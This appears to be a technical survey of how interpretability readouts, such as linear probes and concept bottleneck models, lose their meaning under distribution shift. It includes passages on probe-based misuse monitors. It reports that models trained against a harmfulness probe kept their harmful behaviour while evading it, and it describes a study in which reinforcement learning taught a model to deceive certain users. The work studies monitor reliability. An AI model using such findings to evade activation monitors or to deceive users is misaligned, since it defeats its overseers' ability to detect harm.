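# When interpretable concepts change meaning under distribution shift

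## Concepts, probes and bottlenecks: the background

Interpretability researchers try to read human concepts, such as "true", "harmful" or "striped", from the numbers inside a neural network. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used these numbers from Google's language model Gemma 3 to fit a score that cleanly separated true from false answers to simple factual questions. After a user announced "opposite day" and a few reversed answers followed, the same score ranked false answers above true ones, with nothing in the score itself to show the change.

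A *readout* is any score taken from inside a model and named after a concept. The evidence for the name comes from the data on which researchers fitted and tested the readout. On other data, the readout may follow something else while keeping its name and still giving confident scores, which we call a *change of meaning*. Understanding how this can happen requires knowing how people build readouts.

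### Activations

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The list that a layer produces for an input x is the *activation*, written h(x). We can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per number, often thousands of them. Activations carry a great deal of information about what a model is computing, but as *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes, the raw numbers are opaque to humans.

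A language model computes an activation at every layer for every token, which is a word or part of a word. In the usual design, the transformer, information flows only forward through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with two sentences, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" can't reflect which sense is meant, because the words that show it come later. So researchers have to choose a token position as well as a layer. Lampinen and colleagues used the "Yes" or "No" that answers a question. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the punctuation mark at the end of a statement.

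Most readouts rely on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. If truth has such a *concept direction*, how far a statement's activation lies along it measures how strongly the model represents the statement as true.

### Fitting a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting small linear classifiers to the activations of a finished network, and compared these *probes* to thermometers, since they take a measurement and leave the model alone. The recipe has changed little:

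1. Collect inputs and label each one 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent.
2. Run the model on each input and record h(x).
3. Find weights w and an offset b so that the score s(x) = w·h(x) + b comes out high for the 1s and low for the 0s.
4. Choose a threshold, and treat any input that scores above it as a positive.

Here w·h(x) means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A whole prompt has many activations, and the simplest way to get a single score is to average the scores over tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a baseline that does this to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set their thresholds by minimizing a weighted mix of misses and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

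There are two common ways to do step 3. The simpler one takes the average activation of the positives, μ₁, and of the negatives, μ₀, and sets w = μ₁ − μ₀. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. The other is logistic regression. It converts the score to a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), and searches for the w and b that minimize the cross-entropy,

−Σ [ y log σ(s(x)) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s(x))) ],

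where y is the label. Confident mistakes cost the most under this loss. (*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adds support vector machines and small neural networks to the list of usual choices.)

The two methods can disagree even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which truth has one direction and an unrelated property, say formality, has another at an angle to it. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Truth shifts it 4 to the right and falsehood 4 to the left, while formality shifts it either 3 right and 3 up or 3 left and 3 down. The four combinations are the training statements. The class means are (4, 0) and (−4, 0), so the mass-mean weights are (8, 0). Logistic regression with no penalty on large weights turns toward the direction with the widest gap between the classes, here (1, −1). Both probes have an offset of zero.

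| Statement | Activation | Mass-mean score | Logistic score, up to scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, formal | (7, 3) | 56 | 4 |
| True, informal | (1, −3) | 8 | 4 |
| False, formal | (−1, 3) | −8 | −4 |
| False, informal | (−7, −3) | −56 | −4 |
| New, unlabelled | (2, 5) | 16 | −3 |

With a threshold of zero, both probes classify every training statement correctly. The mass-mean probe's direction is the one along which truth moves the activations, but formality also affects its scores. The logistic probe's direction is tilted so that formality has no effect on its scores. The new activation resembles none of the four training activations. One probe classifies it as true and the other as false, and the training labels are not enough to determine which is right.

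Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected mass-mean probe, which multiplies the weights by the inverse of the within-class covariance and so tilts them in a similar way. They use it only on data from the same source as the training set, and use the plain version otherwise.

The same method applies to image models. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) define "striped" only by a set of photos of striped things. They train a linear classifier to tell the model's activations on these photos from its activations on random photos, and take w as the "striped" direction. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that naming the direction after the photos' label assumes the label describes everything the direction encodes, but a "striped" direction might also encode "red".

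High probe accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the concept. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that it shows only a correlation between activations and a property. Kim and colleagues therefore also tested influence, by measuring the share of zebra photos for which a small step along the "striped" direction would raise the network's "zebra" score. They found that stripes did influence the score, and *FastCAV* (2025) found the same with a faster way of computing the direction.

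### Concept bottleneck models

Probes are used to look for concepts in a network that wasn't trained to represent them, while a *concept bottleneck model* has the concepts built in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as f(g(x)), where g maps the input to a short list of predicted concepts ĉ, and f maps only those concepts to the answer. One of their models predicts ten clinical findings from a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and grades arthritis from them. Another predicts 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour, and uses them to classify it as one of 200 species.

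Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts:

- *Independent* training fits g to the labelled concepts, and fits f to the true concept values. In use, f then receives predicted concepts, which are noisier than what it saw in training.
- *Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, which removes that mismatch.
- *Joint* training fits both parts at once, minimizing over all examples the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ). Here L_Y is the error on the answer y, L_C the error on each concept cⱼ, and λ the weight on getting the concepts right.

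At λ = 0, the joint model is an ordinary network, and nothing in its training ties its units to the named concepts. As λ grows very large, it approaches sequential training. On the birds, joint training misclassified 19.9% of images, against about 24% for independent and sequential training and 17.5% for a standard network. Average concept error was close to 3% under all three schemes, so by that measure joint training appeared to improve accuracy without making the concept predictions worse.

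A *hard* bottleneck passes f only a 0 or a 1 for each concept. A *soft* one passes a probability such as 0.83, and some models pass the logit, the unbounded score from which the probability is computed. Soft values preserve the model's uncertainty, but they can also carry information beyond the concept itself, which is called *leakage*.

The design is appealing because a person can correct it. An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept with the correct value, and f then recomputes the answer. For example, suppose a toy model has two concepts, "horse-like" and "striped", and its zebra score is 4 × horse-like + 4 × striped − 6. On a photo of a zebra in deep shade, g predicts 0.97 for "horse-like" and 0.10 for "striped", which gives a score of −1.72 and a 15% probability of "zebra". If someone who can see the stripes sets "striped" to 1, the score rises to 1.88 and the probability to 87%.

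Interventions fix errors in g and leave f unchanged. *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding* (2021) gives the example of the quagga, a relative of the zebra with brownish stripes. The network correctly identified the animal as a striped member of the horse family, and so classified it as a zebra. No correction to either concept would have helped, and the remedy was a new rule about colour.

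The gains can be large with real models. When Koh and colleagues filled in the true values of just two x-ray findings, the typical error in the arthritis grade (on a scale from 0 to 3) fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For bottlenecks that pass logits, where no single value means "present", they used the 95th percentile of the training scores for a present concept and the 5th for an absent one. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a photo that a model labelled "barbershop" because the concept "a sign that says barbershop" was strongly active, though the photo had no such sign. Setting the concept's contribution to zero corrected the answer. In a systematic test on the ImageNet photo collection, raising the score of every concept labelled as present increased accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%.

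### Features and steering

Sparse autoencoders produce concept directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a wide, shallow network that re-expresses an activation h as a much longer list of *features* z, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀, where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and ‖z‖₀ counts the nonzero features. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the result as a set of linear probes without known labels. After training, another language model often proposes names for the features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball".

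*Steering* uses a direction to change what a model does. One way is to add a concept direction to the activations, as Marks and Tegmark did to make a model treat false statements as true. Another is to fix a feature at a high value and feed the rebuilt activation back into the model. If turning up the "baseball" feature produces text about baseball, that is causal evidence for the name, which a probe's accuracy does not provide. Individual neurons can also be used for detection and steering. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steer about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

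### Measuring a readout

Suppose a "harmful request" probe is run on 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests, and flags 80 of the harmful ones and 45 of the harmless ones. Its *recall*, the share of actual positives that it flags, is 80%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of negatives that it flags, is 5%. Its *accuracy*, the share of all cases that it gets right, is 93.5%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate.

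All three figures depend on the threshold, but *AUROC* does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. If two harmful requests score 4 and 2 and two harmless ones score 3 and 1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. If every score rises by 5, the AUROC is still 0.75, but a threshold of 3.5, which used to flag one request, flags all four. This is called *threshold drift*, where the ranking is preserved but the old threshold no longer works. Choosing a new threshold fixes it, but would not fix a readout that has started to rank cases by some other property.

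Researchers usually compute these figures on a test split, a random portion of the labelled data held back from fitting. Lampinen and colleagues, for instance, fitted on 90% of their questions and held out 10%. A test split shows whether a probe has only memorized its training examples, but it gives little information about the effects of *distribution shift*, any difference between the data people fit a readout on and the data they use it on.

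*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains why with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars and moons differed in outline, number of white pixels and position in the frame. A rule based on any one of these would pass a test on held-out images from the same source. The network had learned to use position, which is a *correlate* here, meaning a property that accompanies the concept in the data without being the concept. Testing on more images of the same kind would not have revealed this, because it would only have made the accuracy estimate more precise. Koh and colleagues give the same caveat about their own concept accuracies, noting that a model that relies on spurious correlations can still score well on a skewed validation set.

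### What people want the names for

People want interpretable concepts partly to explain a model's predictions. A radiologist may want to know whether a severe grade came from bone spurs or a narrowed joint. If the unit labeled "bone spurs" responds to something else, the explanation is false even when the grade is right.

Extra information in a concept matters more when people can correct the concept. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode information about spread in the tumour-grade unit. If it does, a clinician who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

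The newest use of probes is monitoring. A probe reuses activations that the model already computes, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that theirs costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. Their work informed the misuse probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Monitoring through activations may also matter more if reading a model's written reasoning catches less over time. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that this makes activation monitoring more urgent. These monitors run on unlabelled traffic, so if a probe's "harmful" score stops tracking harm, the operator can see a low score for a harmful request and let it through.

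## How a readout comes apart from its label

When a probe labeled "harmful" lets harmful requests through, it may have stopped responding to harm, or it may be responding exactly as it did before. To tell which, we need to say what makes the label correct.

A readout *means* a concept c on a distribution of inputs D if it ranks inputs from D by c, including inputs where c and its usual correlates differ. A readout can therefore mean c on one distribution and not on another. If a correlate matches c on every input in D, no measurement on D can show which of the two the readout means.

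Five situations can look like failure:

| What happened | Ranking by the concept | Remedy | Change of meaning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The concept became rarer or commoner | Same as before | Adjust the probabilities | No |
| Threshold drift | Same as before | Choose a new threshold | No |
| The readout followed a correlate all along | Falls, and may reverse | Refit on data that separate the two | Yes |
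| The model's representation moved | May hold, fall or reverse | Realign or refit the readout | Only if the readout now follows something else |
| The label has no clear application to the new data | Undefined | Decide what the label covers | No answer until then |

### Changes that leave the ranking alone

Suppose harmful requests fall from 10% of traffic to 1%, and a probe has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate throughout. Out of every 1,000 requests, it used to flag 80 harmful and 45 harmless ones, so 64% of its alarms were real. Now it flags 8 harmful and about 50 harmless ones, so 14% of its alarms are real. The probe looks much worse to the operator, even though it responds to each kind of request as it did before.

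This is prior probability shift, which *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines as a change in the class proportions, P(Y), while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X|Y), stays fixed. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to correct for it using Bayes' theorem. If the probe outputs calibrated probabilities, the operator multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. Here the ratio is (1/99)/(1/9) = 1/11, so a request that used to get 80% (odds of 4) now gets 27% (odds of 4/11).

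The correction requires knowing the new proportion. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone can't distinguish prior probability shift from covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of the label given the input does not.

To illustrate threshold drift, suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 2 for harmful requests and −2 for benign ones, and the cut-off is 0. The probe catches 98% of harmful requests and flags 2% of benign ones. If every score then falls by 3, the harmful mean becomes −1, one standard deviation below the cut-off, and recall drops to 16%. The false positive rate drops to almost zero, which might look like an improvement.

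The AUROC is 0.998 both before and after the shift. It is the chance that a random harmful score exceeds a random benign one. The difference between the two scores has mean 4 and standard deviation √2, so this chance is Φ(4/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Moving both means by the same amount does not change the distribution of the difference. Changing the cut-off to −3 restores the original performance.

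The term *concept shift* can mislead here because it usually refers to a change in the relationship between the features and the class labels. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* points out that moving every instance in the same direction can cause such a change. Threshold drift can therefore count as concept shift even though the readout's meaning has not changed.

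Large drifts occur in practice. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, had a language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions as textbook prose, patients' language, clinical shorthand and casual chat. They fitted truth probes on the textbook versions and tested them on the others. The probes' ranking got moderately worse, with AUROC falling by about 0.10 from an average of 0.775, but for one model the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style.

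On a second exam collection, MedMCQA, the probes' AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60, so a new threshold would not have helped. Rewriting the MedMCQA questions in the style of the first collection made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561). Mishra and colleagues suspect, by elimination, that the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written. Whatever the cause, the probes had partly relied on something about the first collection other than medical truth.

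### A correlate that wins the test

Suppose 98% of training requests are either harmful with an alarming word or harmless without one. One candidate readout detects alarming words perfectly, and the other detects harm with 96% accuracy.

| Agreement between alarming words and harm | Accuracy of the word readout | Accuracy of the harm readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% (training and test split) | 98% | 96% |
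| 50% | 50% | 96% |
| 10% | 10% | 96% |

Anyone who chooses a readout by its accuracy on a test split will pick the word readout. Its accuracy falls to chance when the word and the label agree in 50% of cases, and when they agree in only 10%, it is wrong nine times out of ten with no drop in confidence.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) argues that concept probes for image models often reach high accuracy by detecting features that predict the concept but aren't necessary to it. It tests this by comparing ordinary probes with deliberately misaligned ones, which are trained to detect such features.

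Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a milder version of this problem in language models. The probes were trained on prompts from XSTest, which uses alarming words in both harmful and benign requests (killing a person, killing a Python process). On another benchmark, OR-Bench, they flagged 59% to 81% of toxic requests and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of benign requests that only sounded harmful. The probes evidently responded in part to the appearance of harm. Other probes have turned out to detect the format of a request.

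These results also show that more than one fault can occur at once. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, partly because the toxic prompts scored lower overall. The ranking also worsened, with AUROCs falling from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84, so moving the threshold would have fixed only part of the problem.

### When the representation moves

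A linear probe's score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along its weights w. Suppose the classes are round clouds of equal spread, and further training turns the direction that separates them by an angle θ. The separation along the old probe is then multiplied by cos θ. In the worked example, the separation was originally 4. A turn of 30° reduces it to 3.46, with an AUROC of 0.993, and a turn of 90° reduces it to 0. At 120° the separation is −2 and the AUROC is 0.08, so the probe ranks most pairs of examples from the two classes in the wrong order.

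Tsatsos measured turns of 17° to 35° between four base models and their successors, which developers had trained further to chat or reason. Applying the old probes to the successors changed AUROC on XSTest by −0.011 to +0.027. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% that cos θ predicted, probably because some of the movement was in directions that w is insensitive to. A large change in the representation therefore does not prove that a readout has failed.

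Even when a probe fails, the model may still represent the concept elsewhere in activation space. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes lost accuracy as their models went on training. A linear map plus a constant shift, fitted to paired activations without any concept labels, restored their accuracy in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found a more serious failure when it trained models to lower the score of a fixed harmfulness probe. The models' activations crossed the probe's boundary, but the harmful behaviour stayed.

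### When the label doesn't clearly apply

In some new data, the label a readout is meant to predict is not well defined. Exam answers are correct or incorrect, but Mishra and colleagues note that an error in free-form clinical writing can be partly correct or depend on context. A low AUROC there could reflect the labelling rule as much as the probe. "Harmful" has a similar problem. XSTest labels prompts by whether a well-calibrated model should refuse them, while OR-Bench labels them by the verdict of a moderation process. If a probe does well on one and badly on the other, its meaning may have changed, or the two benchmarks may use different definitions of "harmful". Distinguishing these explanations requires first settling what the label covers.

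### The identification argument

Why should we expect readouts to follow correlates at all? The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Several concepts fit the training data equally well.
2. Fitting selects among them by how easily it can use them, and the concept's name plays no part.
3. So the name is underdetermined: the fit doesn't settle which concept the readout will follow where they disagree.

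Premise 1 is strictly true only if the candidates agree on every training example. Ordinary data usually contains exceptions, and these provide evidence to distinguish the concept from the correlate. With 98% agreement, there are 20 such exceptions in every 1,000 examples. But they have to outweigh all the other evidence, and in the example above they didn't, because the readout of the concept itself made 40 errors.

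Linear probes are also ambiguous because many different weights can give the same training scores. Activations in the smallest model that Tsatsos used contain 3,584 numbers, and the training set had 450 prompts, so w can change in at least 3,134 independent directions without changing any training score. Any of these changes could alter the scores on new inputs. The usual penalty on large weights selects one solution based on the size of the weights, which has nothing to do with harm.

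A probe can rely on correlates of a concept even when the concept alone is enough for perfect accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for max-margin classifiers, which, like logistic regression without a penalty, place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points.

Suppose a linear classifier is trained on inputs whose first coordinate carries the concept and whose second carries a correlate. The positives are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negatives are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone classifies all four correctly, with the nearest points at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Weights of (1, 1) also classify all four correctly, and the nearest points are √2 ≈ 1.41 away, the largest distance possible. A classifier trained to maximize this distance therefore weights the correlate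 as heavily as the concept. Given a new input (1, −2), in which the concept is present, it produces a score of −1 and wrongly classifies the concept as absent.

Kumar and colleagues show that this happens whenever the correlated features separate the classes among the points nearest the clean classifier's boundary, even if the correlation is absent everywhere else. Using a second property isn't always harmful, though. In Marks and Tegmark's example of truth and formality, the same kind of tilt removed the influence of formality.

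Premise 2 is also a claim about the algorithm. The name can't guide the optimization, but it can guide the people who choose the training data. XSTest pairs prompts that contain the same alarming words in order to separate "harmful" from "sounds harmful."

Evidence for a readout's label has to come from cases where the candidate concepts differ, and a random test split contains few or none of these. The label may still be correct, since the easiest concept to use may well be the intended one.

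### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested the argument in a game built to make premise 1 exactly true. A system prompt tells a language model that an access flag is 0 or 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The game prescribes the truth for allies and the opposite for rivals. The model replies with one of two letters, and the prompt assigns letters to values afresh in each trial, so the letter itself carries no fixed meaning. Here are two matching trials in which K stands for 1 and L for 0:

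| Label | Ally asks | Rival asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True value of the flag | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

On ally trials, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so fitting a "truth" probe on those trials is the same computation as fitting a "prescribed answer" probe and gives the same weights. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement *perfect aliasing*.

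On rival trials the two labels are opposites, which yields an exact identity. If a is the chance that a random trial with flag 1 outscores a random trial with flag 0, swapping the labels turns the chance into 1 − a. So for a probe fitted on allies and tested on rivals,

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

A truth probe that scores 0.2 is also an answer probe that scores 0.8. Jayabahu checked whether the two scores sum to 1 in 751 combinations of experiment and layer, and found no deviation beyond rounding error. Since this follows from the labels, the result is only a check on the code.

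In the main experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded Google's Gemma-2-9B for truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. Jayabahu then fitted logistic-regression probes to the activations from which the model produces its answer. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted with truth labels on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so truth could still be read from them. Someone who trusted the first probe's name might wrongly conclude from its low score that the model had learned to hide the truth from it.

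The same contrast appeared in four other reward-trained setups across three model families, where the ally-fitted probes scored 0.000 to 0.056 and the mixed ones scored 1.000. The ally-fitted probes also scored near zero without reinforcement learning, at 0.015 and 0.019 in two models that had only been told to deceive rivals.

Two other models, however, learned to give rivals one fixed answer regardless of the flag. Although the labels were just as ambiguous, these models' ally-fitted probes mostly followed the truth, with truth scores of 0.815 and 0.969. We would expect this from the identification argument, since underdetermination doesn't imply that a probe will learn the wrong candidate.

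Besides having unambiguous labels, the mixed probes were fitted on about twice as many examples (700 versus roughly 350), including labelled deceptive trials, which the operator of a real monitor may not have. The result shows that a linear probe could still recover the truth, but not how much of the gain came from separating the labels, because Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal amounts of data.

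A second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B with 15 system prompts and no further training. When Jayabahu fitted a new truth probe on the ally trials of each prompt, the AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as though some prompts reversed the model's representation of truth. But a single probe, fitted under one prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14, so much of the apparent change came from refitting. The gap was largest under a prompt where the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so ordinary validation could not have distinguished them.

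Freezing a probe isn't always the better choice. In a harder version of the game, the model has to work out the flag by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe from the original game fell to 0.282 when applied unchanged to one model in this version, while a new probe reached 1.000.

The study's main weakness is that the prompt states the flag, so a probe might only be detecting a retained copy of the input. The harder version also addresses this by making the model infer the flag. In Gemma, a stated flag was readable by layer 4, while an inferred flag was unreadable through layer 16, after which the mixed probe's AUROC rose to 1.000. This suggests something more than copying. But no model deceived reliably in the harder version, so the main result still applies only to stated flags and one-letter answers.

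A model also doesn't necessarily use the truth information that a probe can read from its activations. In the reward-trained Gemma model, adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. Other researchers have also reported truth and deception probes that score below chance, and Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains those cases. The study shows only that a below-chance score alone isn't evidence that the activations no longer contain information about truth. Adding negated statements to truth data is also based on the idea of fitting probes on cases where the candidates disagree.

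### Reasoning shortcuts

In bottleneck models, the ambiguity is most severe when the concepts have no labels of their own, as is typical for *neuro-symbolic* predictors. In these models, a network extracts concepts from an input, fixed logical rules turn the concepts into an answer, and only the answer is labeled in the training data. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a concept distribution p(C|X) that achieves the maximum likelihood on the training set but doesn't match the true distribution p*(G|X). More data of the same kind won't remove the shortcut, because it already predicts the labeled answers as well as possible.

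Their example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels every pedestrian as a red light will still make the car stop exactly when it should. If engineers then reuse the network's concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into a pedestrian.

Marconato and colleagues also show how to count such solutions. Write α for the map from true concepts g to reported concepts, and β for the rules. If the true concepts determine the answer and can be recovered from the input, the number of deterministic solutions with perfect training performance is the number of maps α for which

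β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

With just the two concepts, the car can face four situations. The model must report an empty road with no red light correctly, because no other report lets the car go. It can report each of the other three situations as any of the three that require stopping. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps from actual to reported situations, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

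Changing the rules, the training data, the objective or the architecture can reduce the number of shortcuts. Training on the ambulance's rule as well, in all four situations, leaves only 3 shortcuts, all of which get the light wrong when a pedestrian is present. If one network receives only the road as input and another receives only the light, no shortcuts remain.

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with sums of digits in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*. Nine pairs of digits add up to 10, so a network could classify every such pair as (8, 2) and still get the sum right. When the training pairs were restricted to two even or two odd digits, their method, which uses one labelled image per digit, identified 96% of digits correctly. An earlier method without the labelled images identified 27%.

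*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the general result that if different concept vectors can produce the same label, fitting the labels perfectly is not enough to identify the concept extractor. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the extra solutions to symmetries in the rules. If swapping two concepts turns one valid solution into another, the rules don't determine which one is right. Ruling out such swaps is necessary to identify the right solution, but in general it isn't sufficient.

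All this assumes that the rules for getting from concepts to an answer are given. Concept bottleneck models usually learn these rules too, which allows more shortcuts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) counts the shortcuts for a task in which the model sees two digits and says whether their sum is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model learns it.

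They say that a model has the *intended semantics* if its concepts match the true ones up to reordering and reversible relabelling, and its final step undoes those changes before applying the right rule. They prove that every model that reaches the maximum likelihood has the intended semantics if four conditions hold:

- The input determines the true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the answer.
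- Spreading probability over two concept vectors that lead to different answers never makes any answer more probable than committing to one of them would.
- The task admits no deterministic shortcuts, whether in the concepts, the final step or both.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Bortolotti and colleagues tested up to six methods, without concept labels, on one task that provably meets the condition and two that don't. The table gives the range of F1 scores across methods. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

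| Task | Free of shortcuts? | F1 for answers | F1 for concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of two digits | Yes | 0.76–0.98 | 0.80–0.99 |
| Whether the sum is odd | No | 0.90–0.99 | 0.07–0.49 |
| Classifying simple scenes (Clevr) | No | 0.99 | 0.19–0.25 |

On the two tasks with shortcuts, no method recovered the intended concepts, including one that was given the correct rule.

In a further experiment on distribution shift, Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck model to predict whether the sum of two digits was odd, using every combination of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. Its F1 was 0.99 on the combinations used in training and 0.01 on the missing one. A model can produce this pattern by extracting only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0) and subtracting the second value from the first. The difference is correct for all the training pairs,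 but an even digit followed by an odd one gives −1 instead of 1.

Labelling every concept raised the score on the missing combination only to 0.40, because the final step could still be wrong. Also training the final step directly on true concepts raised the score to 0.97. So concept labels, which ordinary bottleneck models have, remove much of the ambiguity but not all of it, and they still leave room for leakage.

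### Did the meaning change, or was the name wrong from the start?

When a readout tracks a correlate, it seems odd to say that anything about the readout changed. Its weights are fixed once fitting ends, so each possible activation always gets the same score. The readout that detects alarming words was already detecting them on the training data, where the incorrect label "harmful" happened to cause no problems. When the model's representation changes, however, the label may have been right at first. The same weights then give the same request a different score because the model represents it differently.

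If a readout has always followed a correlate of the concept it is named for, testing it on harmless requests that contain alarming words, for example, can reveal this before deployment. Most of the readout's past verdicts were correct, but every explanation that cited the concept was wrong, even on the training data. If later training instead changes the representation, no test of the original model could have revealed this in advance, but the readout's verdicts from before the change remain valid.

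We can't always tell which description applies. When Lampinen and colleagues' truth score reversed on "opposite day", the model's representation of truth might have moved to the other side of a genuine truth direction. Or the score may have followed the answer that the conversation called for, which in ordinary question-answering is also the true one. Data from ordinary question-answering can't distinguish between these explanations, for the same reason that Jayabahu's ally trials couldn't. "Change of meaning" is therefore best used to describe what the user of a readout encounters, without specifying whether the fault arose during fitting or afterwards.

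## Concept leakage in bottleneck models

Even when a bottleneck model learns from labelled concepts, a unit can predict its own concept accurately and still carry other information that the model's final step uses. This leakage matters most when the data distribution shifts or when a person corrects the unit's value.

Suppose a "striped" unit outputs 0.95 for striped animals on grassland and 0.75 for striped animals in forest. For plain animals, it outputs 0.25 on grassland and 0.05 in forest. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit is 100% accurate, because accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a value falls. The final step can still use the unit's exact output to distinguish grassland from forest.

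### Leakage without joint training

Joint training encourages leakage because errors on the final answer also shape the concept units. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage under joint training and suggested training the concept part without reference to the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that this isn't enough to prevent leakage.

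Mahinpei and colleagues took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They defined two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". Neither digit appears in any image, so the true concept values are always (0, 0) and can't predict whether a digit is odd with better than 50% accuracy. They trained a network to predict only these two concepts, then froze it. A second network learned to predict odd or even from the first network's two probabilities, and was right on 69% of held-out images.

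The first network was trained without any 4s or 5s, so its outputs could only reflect how the other digits differ from one another. Outputs of 0.001 and 0.0001 both correctly indicate that an image is not a 4, but the second network can use the difference between them. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept probability depends on how far an input lies from the concept's decision boundary, so it also contains information about where the input lies relative to the rest of the data. The "is 4" and "is 5" outputs had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the main axis along which the images vary. Position on that axis alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

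This is an extreme case, and the amount of leakage depends on the architecture and training settings. However, concepts don't have to be related to the task to leak. Meaningless concepts defined by random cuts through the input space also leaked, and they leaked more as their number grew.

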